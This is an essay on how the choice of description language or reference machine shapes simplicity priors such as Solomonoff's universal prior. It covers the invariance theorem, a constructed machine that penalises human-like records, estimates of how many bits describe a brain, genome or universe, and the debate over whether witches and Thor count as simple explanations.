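# How the choice of description language affects simplicity priors over agents and minds

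## How a description language assigns probabilities

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence is considered, giving more probability to those with shorter descriptions. It is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. In the usual version, each extra bit (a 0 or 1) in the description halves the probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known prior of this kind in 1964 as a general method for predicting any sequence of observations, and its advocates treat it as an ideal of inductive reasoning.

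Something that takes one word to describe in one language may take a page in another. This difference matters when a hypothesis concerns a mind. People have appealed to short descriptions to argue about whether a god explains thunder more simply than electromagnetism does, and about which motive best accounts for what somebody did. Each answer depends on what the chosen language can express briefly.

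### Code lengths and odds

The link between length and probability is older than Solomonoff's proposal. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates it with a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of four outsiders, 1/64. Someone transmitting the winners of many races in as few bits as possible should give the favourite a one-bit name, the next three horses names of two, three and four bits, and each outsider a six-bit name. The average message is then two bits long, compared with three if all eight names had equal length. The best length for a name is the negative base-2 logarithm of the horse's probability of winning.

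Anyone who has only the list of names can also recover the odds from it, so choosing a language means choosing a prior. Sterkenburg (2026) makes the general point in *Solomonoff Induction* that "simple" is relative to a way of measuring description length in exactly the sense that "probable" is relative to a probability distribution.

The names must be prefix-free, meaning that no name is the beginning of another. With the names 0, 10, 110 and 111, a reader can split the stream 0111010110 into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110 as it arrives. If the names were instead 10, 110, 1 and 0, the stream 110 could be read as one name, two names or three. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over any prefix-free set of names is at most 1, so the terms can serve as probabilities. For 0, 10, 110 and 111, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

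### The reference machine and the universal prior

A prior over everything that can be described needs a language that can describe all of it, and the standard choice is a programming language. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, with a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, once it has that program in coded form. The reference machine, U, is the universal machine used to measure description lengths.

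The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p, and the programs form a prefix-free set. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the shortest program for the random digits usually has to quote them all. No algorithm can compute K for every string, because there is no general way to tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the string.

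To get a prior, feed U with coin tosses. The chance that the tosses begin with a given program p is 2^(−|p|). Adding up these chances over all the programs whose output begins with x gives the universal prior:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over programs p for which U's output begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit U had read when it finished printing x, so nothing is counted twice. The probability that a given bit comes next is the prior of x followed by that bit, divided by the prior of x. Although the coin has no built-in preference for simplicity, short programs dominate the sum because a program n bits longer than another contributes only 2^(−n) as much.

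The coding theorem states that the total probability of all programs that print x and then halt is within constant factors of 2^(−K(x)). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out that these constants depend on the choice of machine, since adding a constant to K multiplies the probability by a constant. Sterkenburg notes that the match between M itself and the single shortest program is a little looser.

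### The invariance theorem

U could be any of infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own K. In the 1960s, Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found that changing U changes K by at most a constant.

The proof needs only a translator. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, there is a string t that turns U into a copy of V for whatever comes next: for every program q, U prints on tq what V prints on q. Take the shortest V-program q for some object x. Then tq is a U-program for x, perhaps not the shortest one, and so

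K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|.

The length of t does not depend on x. A translator s in the other direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |s|. The two complexities of any object therefore differ by at most the larger of |t| and |s|, which need not be equal.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff build such a machine in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (2004). They number all the programming languages and put e zeros and a 1 in front of any program written in language number e, so translation adds e + 1 bits. "Universal" must mean that the machine can run any program from another language in this way, by adding a fixed prefix for that language. A machine that required each bit of a simulated program to be written twice could compute all the same things, but its description lengths would double instead of increasing by a constant.

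Kolmogorov expected the constant to be small enough that estimates from reasonable machines would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", and he concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is defined almost uniquely. That is reasonable for a long novel, but differences of this size matter greatly when choosing between two hypotheses, because one hundred bits changes the prior odds by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

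### Two toy languages

A small example shows how much room the theorem leaves. Languages A and B can print strings of sixteen bits and nothing else. In language A:

- 0 prints sixteen zeros;
- 10 prints eight zeros and then eight ones;
- 110, followed by any sixteen bits, prints those sixteen bits;
- 111, followed by a program in language B, runs that program.

Language B is the same as language A except that its instruction 0 prints 0110100011100101, a string with no evident pattern, and its instruction 111 runs programs written in language A.

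| String | Shortest program in A | Shortest program in B | 2^(−K) in A | 2^(−K) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen zeros | 0 (1 bit) | 1110 (4 bits) | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Eight zeros, eight ones | 10 (2 bits) | 10 (2 bits) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0110100011100101 | 1110 (4 bits) | 0 (1 bit) | 1/16 | 1/2 |

B ranks the strings in the reverse order of A. Neither language is universal, but the theorem still holds because its proof used only the fact that each language can run the other's programs. The translator is three bits long in both directions, so no string's complexity changes by more than three bits. But the odds of the sixteen zeros against the patternless string go from 8 to 1 in favour to 8 to 1 against, a change by a factor of 64. Counting every program instead of only the shortest changes the probabilities little. In A the three probabilities become roughly 0.508, 0.286 and 0.063.

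B is no more rigged than A, since the sixteen zeros are wired into A in the same way that an arbitrary string is wired into B. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, puts the problem in terms of Nelson Goodman's riddle about the word "grue" (green if already observed, otherwise blue). Which program is shorter depends on which operations the language has as primitives. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, and someone who has seen ten zeros and reasons with that machine may expect a one.

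A description language doesn't have to be contrived to produce odd rankings. The essay *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* lists the shortest expressions for whole numbers in a grammar with only 1, plus, times and brackets. Eleven takes 23 symbols, because it is prime and has to be written as a sum of eleven 1s. Twelve takes only 19, because it can be written as three times four.

### What "only a constant" guarantees

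For predicting a long sequence the constant does little harm, and the reason fits in a few lines. Suppose some program of K bits prints an infinite sequence. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the universal prior of every opening stretch of the sequence, so the prior of each stretch is at least 2^(−K). The prior of a stretch is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave, step by step, to the symbols that in fact came next. Take natural logarithms, use the fact that 1 − a is never more than −ln a, and the result is

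Σ (1 − probability given to the symbol that came next) ≤ K ln 2.

The sum is finite even though it runs over the whole infinite future. Rathmanner and Hutter also give Solomonoff's extension to random sequences. If a computable random process μ generates the data, the expected sum of squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the inequality behind this bound as a theorem: M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x) for every process ρ in a very broad class that includes all computable processes.

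Changing the machine raises K by at most the length of the program needed to translate between the old machine and the new one. Each bit of that length adds at most ln 2, about 0.69, to the bound on total prediction error over all time. A 300-bit translator therefore adds at most about 208, equivalent to 208 completely wrong predictions.

A second guarantee is that two reasoners who start from different reference machines and see the same data will, with probability one, come to agree. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. Neth derives this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins and the fact that any universal prior gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it.

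The guarantee has exceptions. Sterkenburg points out that for any pair of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The guarantee also applies to the universal prior, which is uncomputable. Every computable substitute predicts badly on a sequence whose next bit is never the one to which it gives the higher probability. Two substitutes can fail on different sequences, and Neth argues that nothing then ensures that they ever agree.

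The third reason is that an agent's actions partly determine what data it sees. In prediction, changing the reference machine adds only a constant number of errors. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with AIXI, an idealised agent that picks its actions using the universal prior. There can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, because with a bad reference machine it may never try the action that would have corrected it.

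### What the constant leaves open

For any two fixed machines, the difference between the complexities they assign to a sequence, divided by the sequence's length, goes to zero as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed and the machines can vary, the difference "can be literally anything", as Sterkenburg puts it.

For any object x, however intricate, we can build a universal machine on which x has a complexity of one bit. The machine prints x when its input begins with 0. When the input begins with 1, it drops that bit and runs the rest on U. Every other object's complexity is at most one bit higher than on U. This is also a case of lopsided translation, since the new machine needs one bit to imitate U, while U needs a full description of x to imitate the new machine. A small variation gives x nearly all the probability. If the machine runs programs on U only when the first ten bits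 are zeros, and prints x otherwise, random input yields x more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept the one-bit result but call it a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in pathological designs, because nobody could build such a machine without already knowing x. They assume a "natural" reference machine and admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Others have proposed tests for choosing a language. Without such a test, appealing to simplicity alone does not limit the probability of any single object, and people who ask about minds usually want a verdict on a single case.

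More data will often correct a bad prior, but it cannot change the odds between two hypotheses that give the same probability to every possible observation. By Bayes' rule, the odds after some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses gave to that evidence. Here that ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at the value set by the description language, which is 2 to the power of the difference in description length.

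This does not contradict the convergence theorem, which is about predictions, because predictions do not determine how much probability each hypothesis has. The following example expands on one Lang gives in the discussion under Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. One process prints only zeros, a second prints only ones, and a third tosses a fair coin once, then prints only zeros or only ones depending on the result. Assigning each process a probability of one third gives the same predictions as assigning one half to each of the first two and zero to the third, so no data could ever favour one assignment over the other. Lang also shows that if each hypothesis is weighted by the chance that random bits spell out its code, changing the machine can alter the weights by more than any constant factor, even though the predictions for strings still change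 only by a constant factor.

For minds this is the gap that matters most. Two accounts of what somebody wants may agree about everything that person would ever do.

### Which object the description describes

K applies to anything a program can output in binary form, including strings, functions and numbers. Calling a mind simple or complex is therefore ambiguous without specifying what the program must output. There are at least six candidates, and their complexities can differ greatly even in the same description language.

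The first candidate is a *record of behaviour*, such as the list of moves a chess player made last night. Even a complex person leaves a very simple record by sitting still for an hour. The player's *policy* is a rule that specifies what she would do in every situation, including positions she will never meet. A deterministic policy and a list of the situations that arose determine the record, so the record's shortest description is at most a constant longer than the shortest description of the policy and the list together.

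A *planner–reward pair* describes a policy in two parts. The reward function scores outcomes (a win is good, a draw is tolerable), and the planner turns those scores into moves. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so the policy's shortest description is at most a constant longer than the pair's. But many pairs produce the same policy, and observing behaviour cannot distinguish between them.

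"She took the missing bishop" is a *hypothesis that cites a mind*. It is short because it refers to her with a word the listener already has and doesn't describe how she works. A large part of the dispute about gods and witches as explanations is whether a language may assign such a short code to a word like this.

A world that contains a mind may have a much shorter description than the mind itself. A program that counts upwards in binary is a few lines long, yet its endless output includes every book ever written and every record of behaviour. This doesn't make any of those books simple, because a program that prints only one of them must also specify where to start and stop, and for most books that specification is about as long as the book.

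The last candidate is the address, *an observer's place in a world*. Lang points out that a hypothesis meant to predict somebody's actual observations has to describe both the universe and where in space and time that observer is. The laws of physics might have a short description and the address a long one, and a different reference machine can change the length of either.

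## A description language that makes human minds improbable

Some description languages make human-like minds improbable, and two lines are enough to define one. Records of behaviour are the easiest to penalise, because a finite record is a string and a machine can inspect strings. The machine V below is an unpublished example made for this report. Its parts are standard, and readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

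### The penalising machine

Take an ordinary universal machine U and a set S of records of human-like behaviour, for instance transcripts of typing that pass some test. S is decidable, which means that some program can take any string and correctly answer, after a finite time, whether it belongs to S. Pick a whole number n, and let z be the string made of a 1 followed by n zeros. V then works as follows:

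- V(0p) = U(p), unless U(p) is in S, in which case V runs for ever;
- V(zp) = U(p), whether or not U(p) is in S.

On any other input V also runs for ever.

V is universal in the strict sense that the invariance theorem requires, because the fixed prefix z lets it run every program of U unchanged. V's programs are also prefix-free, because any two of them either start with different bits or differ only in p, and U's programs are prefix-free.

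A string outside S can use the short route, so it costs one bit more on V than on U. A string in S has only the long route:

K_V(x) = K_U(x) + 1 if x is not in S

K_V(x) = K_U(x) + n + 1 if x is in S

Switching from U to V therefore lowers the odds of any human-like record against any other string by a factor of 2^n. Suppose the shortest program on U for a human transcript has 5,000 bits and the shortest for a rival record has 5,020. U then makes the transcript 2^20 times as probable as its rival, or about a million to one. With n = 100, the lengths on V are 5,101 and 5,021, so the rival is 2^80 times as probable as the transcript.

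Counting every program instead of only the shortest makes almost no difference. A string outside S can also be printed by the long route, which adds slightly to its weight, so the odds of a string in S against one outside it fall by a factor of 2^n + 1 instead of 2^n. This factor is the same for every member of S, so it also applies to S as a whole. If coin tosses supply the program, the odds that V prints a human-like record rather than some other output are 2^n + 1 times lower than on U. Replacing S with its complement gives a machine on which those odds are higher than on U by the same factor.

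### What it costs to translate

To run V's programs, U needs an interpreter that contains the test for S and the number n. If both have short definitions, the interpreter is short. A round number like a million takes few bits to specify, so a million-bit penalty can add very little to the interpreter's length.

In the other direction, running U on V requires the prefix z, which is n + 1 bits long. No shorter translator works, because one that began with 0 could never print a member of S. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found the same asymmetry in translator length for machines they rigged against an idealised agent. So a language's short definition on a familiar machine is no evidence that its bias is small. A test that excludes V has to take U as its standard and measure the length of the translator needed to run U on V.

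A short definition of S is less accurate. A complete list of the transcripts that people have produced is finite and therefore decidable, but V's definition would have to include the whole list. A check for grammatical English is far shorter, but it would penalise a program that prints weather bulletins and miss a person who types in Finnish.

### Flipping the bits

The penalty is also easy to avoid by flipping every bit of a transcript x in S. Plain English text is usually stored with eight bits per character, the first of which is 0. In the flipped version, each character starts with a 1, so a test for ordinary transcripts rejects it. Flipping the bits again recovers x, so the flipped version contains the same information about the person.

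On U, the complexities of the two versions differ by at most c bits, because adding a c-bit instruction, "run the following program and flip its output", turns a program for either version into a program for the other. On V, the flipped version has complexity at most K_U(x) + c + 1, while the original has complexity K_U(x) + n + 1. The flipped version is therefore at least n − c bits simpler on V. If c is 20 and n is 1,000, the unreadable flipped version is at least 2^980 times as probable on V as the readable original.

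The designer can add flipped transcripts to S, but somebody can then reverse the order of the bits or swap neighbouring pairs. For any two strings there is a reversible recipe that exchanges them, so a set safe against every re-encoding would have to contain every string, and the penalty would apply equally to everything. V therefore penalises a file format that people happen to use for recording human behaviour.

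### Where the penalty fails

V works only because a program can test whether a transcript is in S. If S instead contained programs for human-like policies, membership would depend on what a program would do in every possible situation. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general test for any such property, unless all programs have it or none do.

No program can test whether an arbitrary program behaves like a person. Given any program h, we can write a second program that runs h and then, if h stops, behaves like a certain person. The second program behaves like a person exactly when h stops, so a test for human-like policies would also determine whether an arbitrary program stops, which Turing proved no program can do. V can still penalise policies written out as finite tables, or whatever a program does within a fixed time on a fixed list of situations.

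Evidence can also offset the penalty. An observation provides one bit of evidence for a hypothesis if that hypothesis made it twice as probable as the rival hypothesis did. If a human-like account of some typing gives each letter, on average, twice the probability that its best rival does, then a hundred letters cancel a hundred-bit penalty. Cancelling a billion-bit penalty would take a billion letters, or more than six years of non-stop typing at 300 letters a minute.

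As a general remedy for bad machines, Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting everything already known, up to the whole of science, in front of the new data. The string is then always long, so the choice of machine hardly affects predictions of what comes next. This helps against a V fixed in advance with a modest n, but the definition of V doesn't limit n. The remedy fails if n is larger than the number of bits of evidence in the whole of science.

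Some rival hypotheses also stay consistent with the evidence for a long time. A transcript that is human up to its last line and then turns into gibberish is not in S, so it avoids the n-bit penalty and needs extra bits only to describe the break. Until the break, it matches the real transcript exactly. Someone predicting with V would therefore keep expecting the typist to start producing gibberish. When the typist carries on, that rival is ruled out and another with a later break takes its place. The bound on total prediction error still applies, so with n = 100 these false alarms can cause at most about 70 wrong predictions. A penalty of this kind would be permanent between two hypotheses that agree about every possible observation, such as two accounts of one person's motives.

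### Three descriptions of one human

Ordinary programming languages have no clause like V's. In these languages, the length of a description of a human varies by about twelve orders of magnitude, depending on how the description works.

| Description | Length in bits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the connections in one adult brain | 4 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^16 | How each neuron responds; the rest of the body |
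| A genome | At most 6 × 10^9 | The cell and the womb; chance; experience |
| Physical laws and a location | 16,000 to 160,000, plus a few hundred | The outcomes of random events |

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes between 36 and 37 bits. The Salk Institute (2024) reported that the strength of a synapse carries between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. A list of connections that goes through the neurons in order and gives each one's targets and synapse strengths therefore needs about 41 bits per synapse.

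Even here, the number of bits depends heavily on the format. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gets 10^22 bits for the human brain by giving one bit to every possible pair among 10^11 neurons, although only about one pair in a hundred million is connected. But 41 bits per synapse may be too few. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open which biological details a faithful copy needs. Their candidates include individual proteins, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Nobody can check yet because no synapse-level map of a human brain exists. The largest sample anyone has imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre.

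The human genome has 3 billion base pairs with four options for each, which gives 6 × 10^9 bits, about as much as a compact disc holds. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing the wiring of the cortex alone would take at least 10^15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. The paper concludes that the genome specifies rules for wiring. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

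Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether short rules can produce a useful network. They trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits, and trained a second network, with about 2,000, to generate the connection strengths of the first. The generated network got 94 per cent of the digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent for one trained in the usual way. With the description reduced to a thousandth of the original size, it still got 79 per cent right. This is good evidence that a capable network can have a much shorter description than the list of its connections. But the method preserves the ability without the exact connection strengths, so it gives a short description of some network that reads digits, not of the particular one the researchers began with.

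The same distinction settles an apparent disagreement about brains. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* appeals to Chaitin's work to argue that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that build it, so the brain must be many orders of magnitude simpler than its wiring diagram appears. *Lost in translation* starts from a similar figure for the genome, 6 × 10^9 bits, and a far more cautious one for the brain, at least 10^14 bits, and concludes that a great deal of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. Both arguments fit the inequality

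K(adult brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(developmental setting) + K(chance and experience) + a constant.

Chaitin's principle holds only if "data" includes all the terms on the right, and the last of them may be enormous. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* notes that random gene expression and other developmental noise introduce variation that nobody could predict from the genome. Experience adds more variation, and *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of the brain's map of space. A young rat forms one the first time it explores outside the nest, so the tendency is innate, but the map's contents depend on where the rat has been. A genome with its setting describes the kind of brain a newborn human has, but a description of a particular forty-year-old must also include what happened to that person over forty years.

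The setting also adds to the length of the description, because a genome does nothing outside a cell and a general-purpose machine has no built-in chemistry. One way to supply the chemistry is to start from the laws of physics, but those laws produced the genome, so the description no longer needs to include it separately.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, roughly estimates the length of this description. He estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. A program that simulates a universe does not single out anybody in it, so he adds a pointer of 111 bits, which is far shorter than the program for the laws: 75 bits to pick the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among eight planets, and 33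 for one person among seven billion.

Hutter's pointer is slightly too short, because "the person with this number" works only if the program can recognise stars, planets and people, and recognising people might take many bits. Coordinates avoid this problem. Locating a person-sized box anywhere in the visible universe takes about 90 bits for each of three dimensions, and specifying one second in the universe's history takes about 59, so the total is still only about 330 bits.

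Randomness is a much bigger difficulty. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many events, so a program for the laws doesn't determine which history took place. Hutter acknowledges that recording the outcomes adds "huge additive constants" to an otherwise elegant theory. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so the program needs no record of outcomes, but the pointer has to specify the branch, which adds about as many bits as the record would. The extra bits would disappear only if, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed, a short program generates what looks like chance.

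A counting argument shows that none of the three descriptions can avoid the bits needed to specify chance outcomes. There are fewer than 2^(r−k) programs shorter than r − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the possible results of r coin tosses can have a program that short. If pure chance determined r bits of a person's brain wiring, then almost certainly every complete description of that wiring is at least about r bits long. The list of connections includes those bits among the synapses, the genome must be supplemented with them, and the laws of physics must be combined with a record of outcomes or a pointer that contains them.

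### Complex but not improbable

When several programs print the same object, the shortest contributes the most to the object's prior probability. Hutter explains this without assuming any preference for short programs. Suppose we choose uniformly among all programs of up to L bits, where L is very large. If a program of length l prints the object, so does the same program followed by any string of bits that the machine never reads, and there are about 2^(L−l) such strings. A program one bit shorter can be followed by twice as many strings, so it is counted twice as often.

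The comparison is fair only between programs with the same output. The genome's 6 × 10^9 bits aren't an alternative to the wiring list as a description of one adult, because they don't determine that adult's wiring. It would be equally wrong to quote Hutter's 160,000 bits as the complexity of a human being without mentioning the random events.

Even if r really is around 10^15, so that every description of a particular adult is immensely long, a simplicity prior need not rate humans as wildly improbable. If c bits describe the general plan and r bits describe the details determined by chance, each possible adult has a probability of about 2^(−c−r). But there are 2^r possible adults, so together they have a probability of about 2^(−c). The individual detail makes each person complex but doesn't affect the probability that somebody of this kind exists. Similarly, a litre of air contains more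 than 10^22 molecules, and a full account of their positions would be far longer than any wiring list, but it isn't surprising that a bottle contains air.

V adds n bits to the description length of every member of S and adds no new members to compensate, so the whole class becomes less probable. But S contains only bare transcripts. If a program prints the entire history of a universe, people included, its output is not a transcript, and V adds only one bit to its description length. Someone reasoning with V could therefore find a populated universe as plausible as it is under U, yet consider a transcript of anything its inhabitants typed very improbable. To penalise populated worlds too, S would have to include every finite history that contains a human-like transcript. That set is also decidable, but it includes every sufficiently long output of a program that only counts upwards in binary.

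## Witches, gods and the human brain as reference machine

Some languages, including English, have the opposite problem to V and make minds seem too simple. People often state Occam's razor as advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein suggested a candidate that could be used for any event: "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it."

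### What the listener already knows

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, uses this joke in *Occam's Razor* (2007) to argue that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity. Heinlein's sentence is short because the listener already knows what a witch is. A speaker could shorten it to "Fnord!", but would first have to tell the listener what "Fnord!" stands for. "Witch" is also a label that had to be explained, but everybody learned its meaning long ago.

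Yudkowsky's other example is Thor. When the Norse saw lightning, they supposed somebody powerful was angry. Anger seems simple to people because they don't see the neural circuitry that produces it. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, take much longer to explain to people because they have no inborn vocabulary for calculus. For a computer the ranking is reversed, since a program that simulates the equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an emotional mind.

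Yudkowsky takes the computer's ranking as the right one, and adds that anyone who dislikes Turing machines can use another language by adding an interpreter of constant length. But an interpreter that let a computer understand "Thor was angry" as a person does would have to contain a working model of anger. If that took ten million bits, the invariance theorem would allow the odds between Thor and Maxwell to change by a factor of about 2^10,000,000. So the theorem cannot show that the computer's ranking is right.

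His other argument doesn't depend on how long a mind's description is. Suppose someone wants to tell a friend that a coin produced the sequence 0101010101 and that the witch caused it. The message must still include the sequence, because "she did it" doesn't specify what she did, so blaming her only makes the message longer. One reader objected that a witch might like tidy patterns, which would make 0101010101 more likely than a jumble. Yudkowsky answered that the message would then contain the accusation, a rule for the pattern and any data the rule leaves open, and that dropping the accusation would save bits.

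Saying that the witch wanted exactly this result doesn't help either. If a coin gives HTTHHT, that result is 64 times more likely if somebody fixed the coin to produce it than if the coin is fair. But the hypothesis that somebody fixed it has to spell out the six results, which takes six more bits, lowers its prior by a factor of 64 and cancels the gain.

### A person with endless paper

In December 2018 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked whether a human brain could be the reference machine. He imagined a simulated person in an empty room with an infinite notebook. The input is a string of instructions in English, and the output is a coded record of what somebody sees and hears. On this machine, Heinlein's sentence is one of the shortest hypotheses. Habryka saw no reason to prefer a Python interpreter, since a prior is meant to come before any knowledge of physics.

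Formally, the brain machine qualifies as universal. It can run any Python program if the instructions begin with "Run the following Python program", which is the kind of fixed prefix that universality requires. The person following the instructions must also live forever, make no mistakes and always know where an instruction ends. Nobody meets these conditions, but Turing's machine was also an idealisation of a clerk working with pencil and paper.

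Running Python programs on the brain machine takes far fewer extra bits than running the brain machine's programs in Python. If the instruction to run Python takes 1,000 bits, then no object is more than 1,000 bits more complex on the brain machine than in Python. Translating in the other direction requires a Python simulation of the whole person. V could be designed to make human-like records arbitrarily improbable, but the brain machine can add at most those 1,000 bits to a hypothesis that is simple in Python. Its bias comes from giving hypotheses about people much shorter descriptions than Python does.

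A brain is no better than Python at compressing some data, such as noise. If a simple random process produced the data, a code based on what a witch would do uses more bits than necessary, as a code that ignored the odds did in the eight-horse race.

A more serious objection is that a brain has already learned a great deal. The person in the room knows about doors, dogs and thunderstorms, so the machine's odds resemble a posterior (the odds someone holds after seeing evidence) more than a prior. This can lead us to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the person has watched twenty storms follow twenty quarrels and has come to see witches as a natural explanation. If we then test the witch hypothesis against those same storms, we count them once in the hypothesis's short description and again in the test.

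Starting from a posterior is sensible for observations the person hasn't yet made. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend the same thing when they advise putting existing science in front of new data. Their version makes the evidence explicit, so others can check it, whereas a brain mixes evidence with inborn habits, including a readiness to read motives into what people do. The objection is also stronger for anyone who treats a prior as a measure of how much to care about each possible world, because learning more about the actual world is no reason to care differently about the others.

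### The witch's bill

Suppose that an hour after a farmer quarrels with the lady down the street, lightning splits his oak. One hypothesis is that she is a witch and did it. The other is a program for the physics of weather, light and electricity. The figures are invented, apart from the length of Heinlein's sentence:

- In Python, the witch takes 10,000,000 bits, because somebody has to program her mind, and the physics takes 100,000.
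- On the brain machine, Heinlein's sentence has 48 characters, or about 400 bits at eight bits each. The physics takes 101,000 bits, since the person gets a 1,000-bit instruction to run the Python program.
- Under either hypothesis, another 50 bits specify which tree the lightning hit and when.

The data might also include footage from a farmyard camera, showing hens walking about and shadows moving slowly across a gate. Uncompressed, the footage takes 8,000,000 bits. Physics predicts much of it, since gates stay where they are and shadows move steadily, so only 2,000,000 bits remain to be specified. "She did it" is compatible with any footage, so it saves no bits.

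| Language and data | Witch (bits) | Physics (bits) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, lightning only | 10,000,050 | 100,050 | Physics, by 9,900,000 |
| Brain machine, lightning only | 450 | 101,050 | Witch, by 100,600 |
| Python, lightning and footage | 18,000,050 | 2,100,050 | Physics, by 15,900,000 |
| Brain machine, lightning and footage | 8,000,450 | 2,101,050 | Physics, by 5,899,400 |

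On the brain machine, the witch explanation starts ahead of physics, but each bit of footage gives physics an advantage of three quarters of a bit, so physics overtakes it after about 134,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes.

A more careful accuser would blame the lady only for the lightning. On the brain machine, this means adding "Everything went as usual." (25 characters, or 200 bits) before Heinlein's sentence. The person knows what farmyards look like, so assume the footage again takes 2,000,000 bits. The total is 2,000,650 bits, which is 100,400 fewer than for the physics program, and no amount of ordinary footage will close the gap. But the same description without the witch takes only 2,000,250 bits, so the accusation again adds 400 bits without shortening the rest of the description.

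Adding the witch takes 400 bits on the brain machine, so she must save at least that many by making something more predictable. Suppose lightning keeps hitting the trees of people who have just quarrelled with her, and each strike takes 10 bits to specify if she is a witch and 50 if she isn't. On the brain machine, ten strikes are enough to make up the 400 bits. In Python, where adding her to the physics program takes ten million bits, it would take 250,000 strikes. Long before then, the shortest Python program would instead include a bare rule that lightning hits the trees of whoever quarrels with this woman, because that rule needs no program for her mind.

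All of this assumes that somebody has thought of the better hypothesis. Nobody can search through every program, and the witch may be the shortest explanation known to a person who has never heard of electricity. Picking the shortest known description then leads that person to believe in magic, when the sensible conclusion is that a good explanation exists but nobody has found it yet.

### Whether Thor must pay for his brain

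Ten million bits may be too large a complexity penalty for positing a mind. If a short physics program produces a world full of people, then specifying one more person in that world takes only an address of a few hundred bits. Nobody cites the complexity of brains as a reason to doubt that a neighbour called Bob exists. Someone who sees a distant fire may reasonably suspect that a person lit it, even though a person is far more complex than a spark.

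The Norse, too, knew plenty of angry people. In their myths Thor has a father and a mother, so he is a product of the world's history like anyone else. On this view, his brain should add very little to the length of the world's description, and his power over the weather makes him improbable.

I think this is right about Bob but underestimates Thor's complexity. A program that gives Thor his power has to make lightning strike where he wants it to. Physics has no quantity for wanting, as it has for charge and mass, so the program must work out what Thor wants from the state of his brain. Hutter's pointer to "the person with this number" had a similar problem because the program had to recognise people, but recognising a wish is probably harder. Thor's brain may take fewer bits to describe, but the program must still specify what a wish is.

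If Thor is one of the basic laws, nothing else in the theory shortens the description of his mind. The postulates of modern physics don't include brains, and a theory that started with one would need a full description of it.

The Norse also had good reason to use a language with short words for people and animals, because people and animals caused much of what happened around them. Ranking everyday explanations by the length of a computer program would have served them badly. Even a giant animal under the ground was a fair guess about the cause of earthquakes for people who had often felt the ground shake under cattle. Such guesses failed when people investigated storms and earthquakes, and we can describe that failure in English as well as in Python.

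Yudkowsky's comparison also depends on Thor being emotional. An intelligence without human feelings might have a short description. The idealised agent AIXI, for example, can be defined in a few lines. If a general recipe for intelligence is that short, a powerful mind might not take many more bits to describe than the laws of physics. The program would still have to specify goals that lead to this world rather than another, and much of the argument about whether God is simple concerns where those goals come from.

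### Swinburne's case for a simple God

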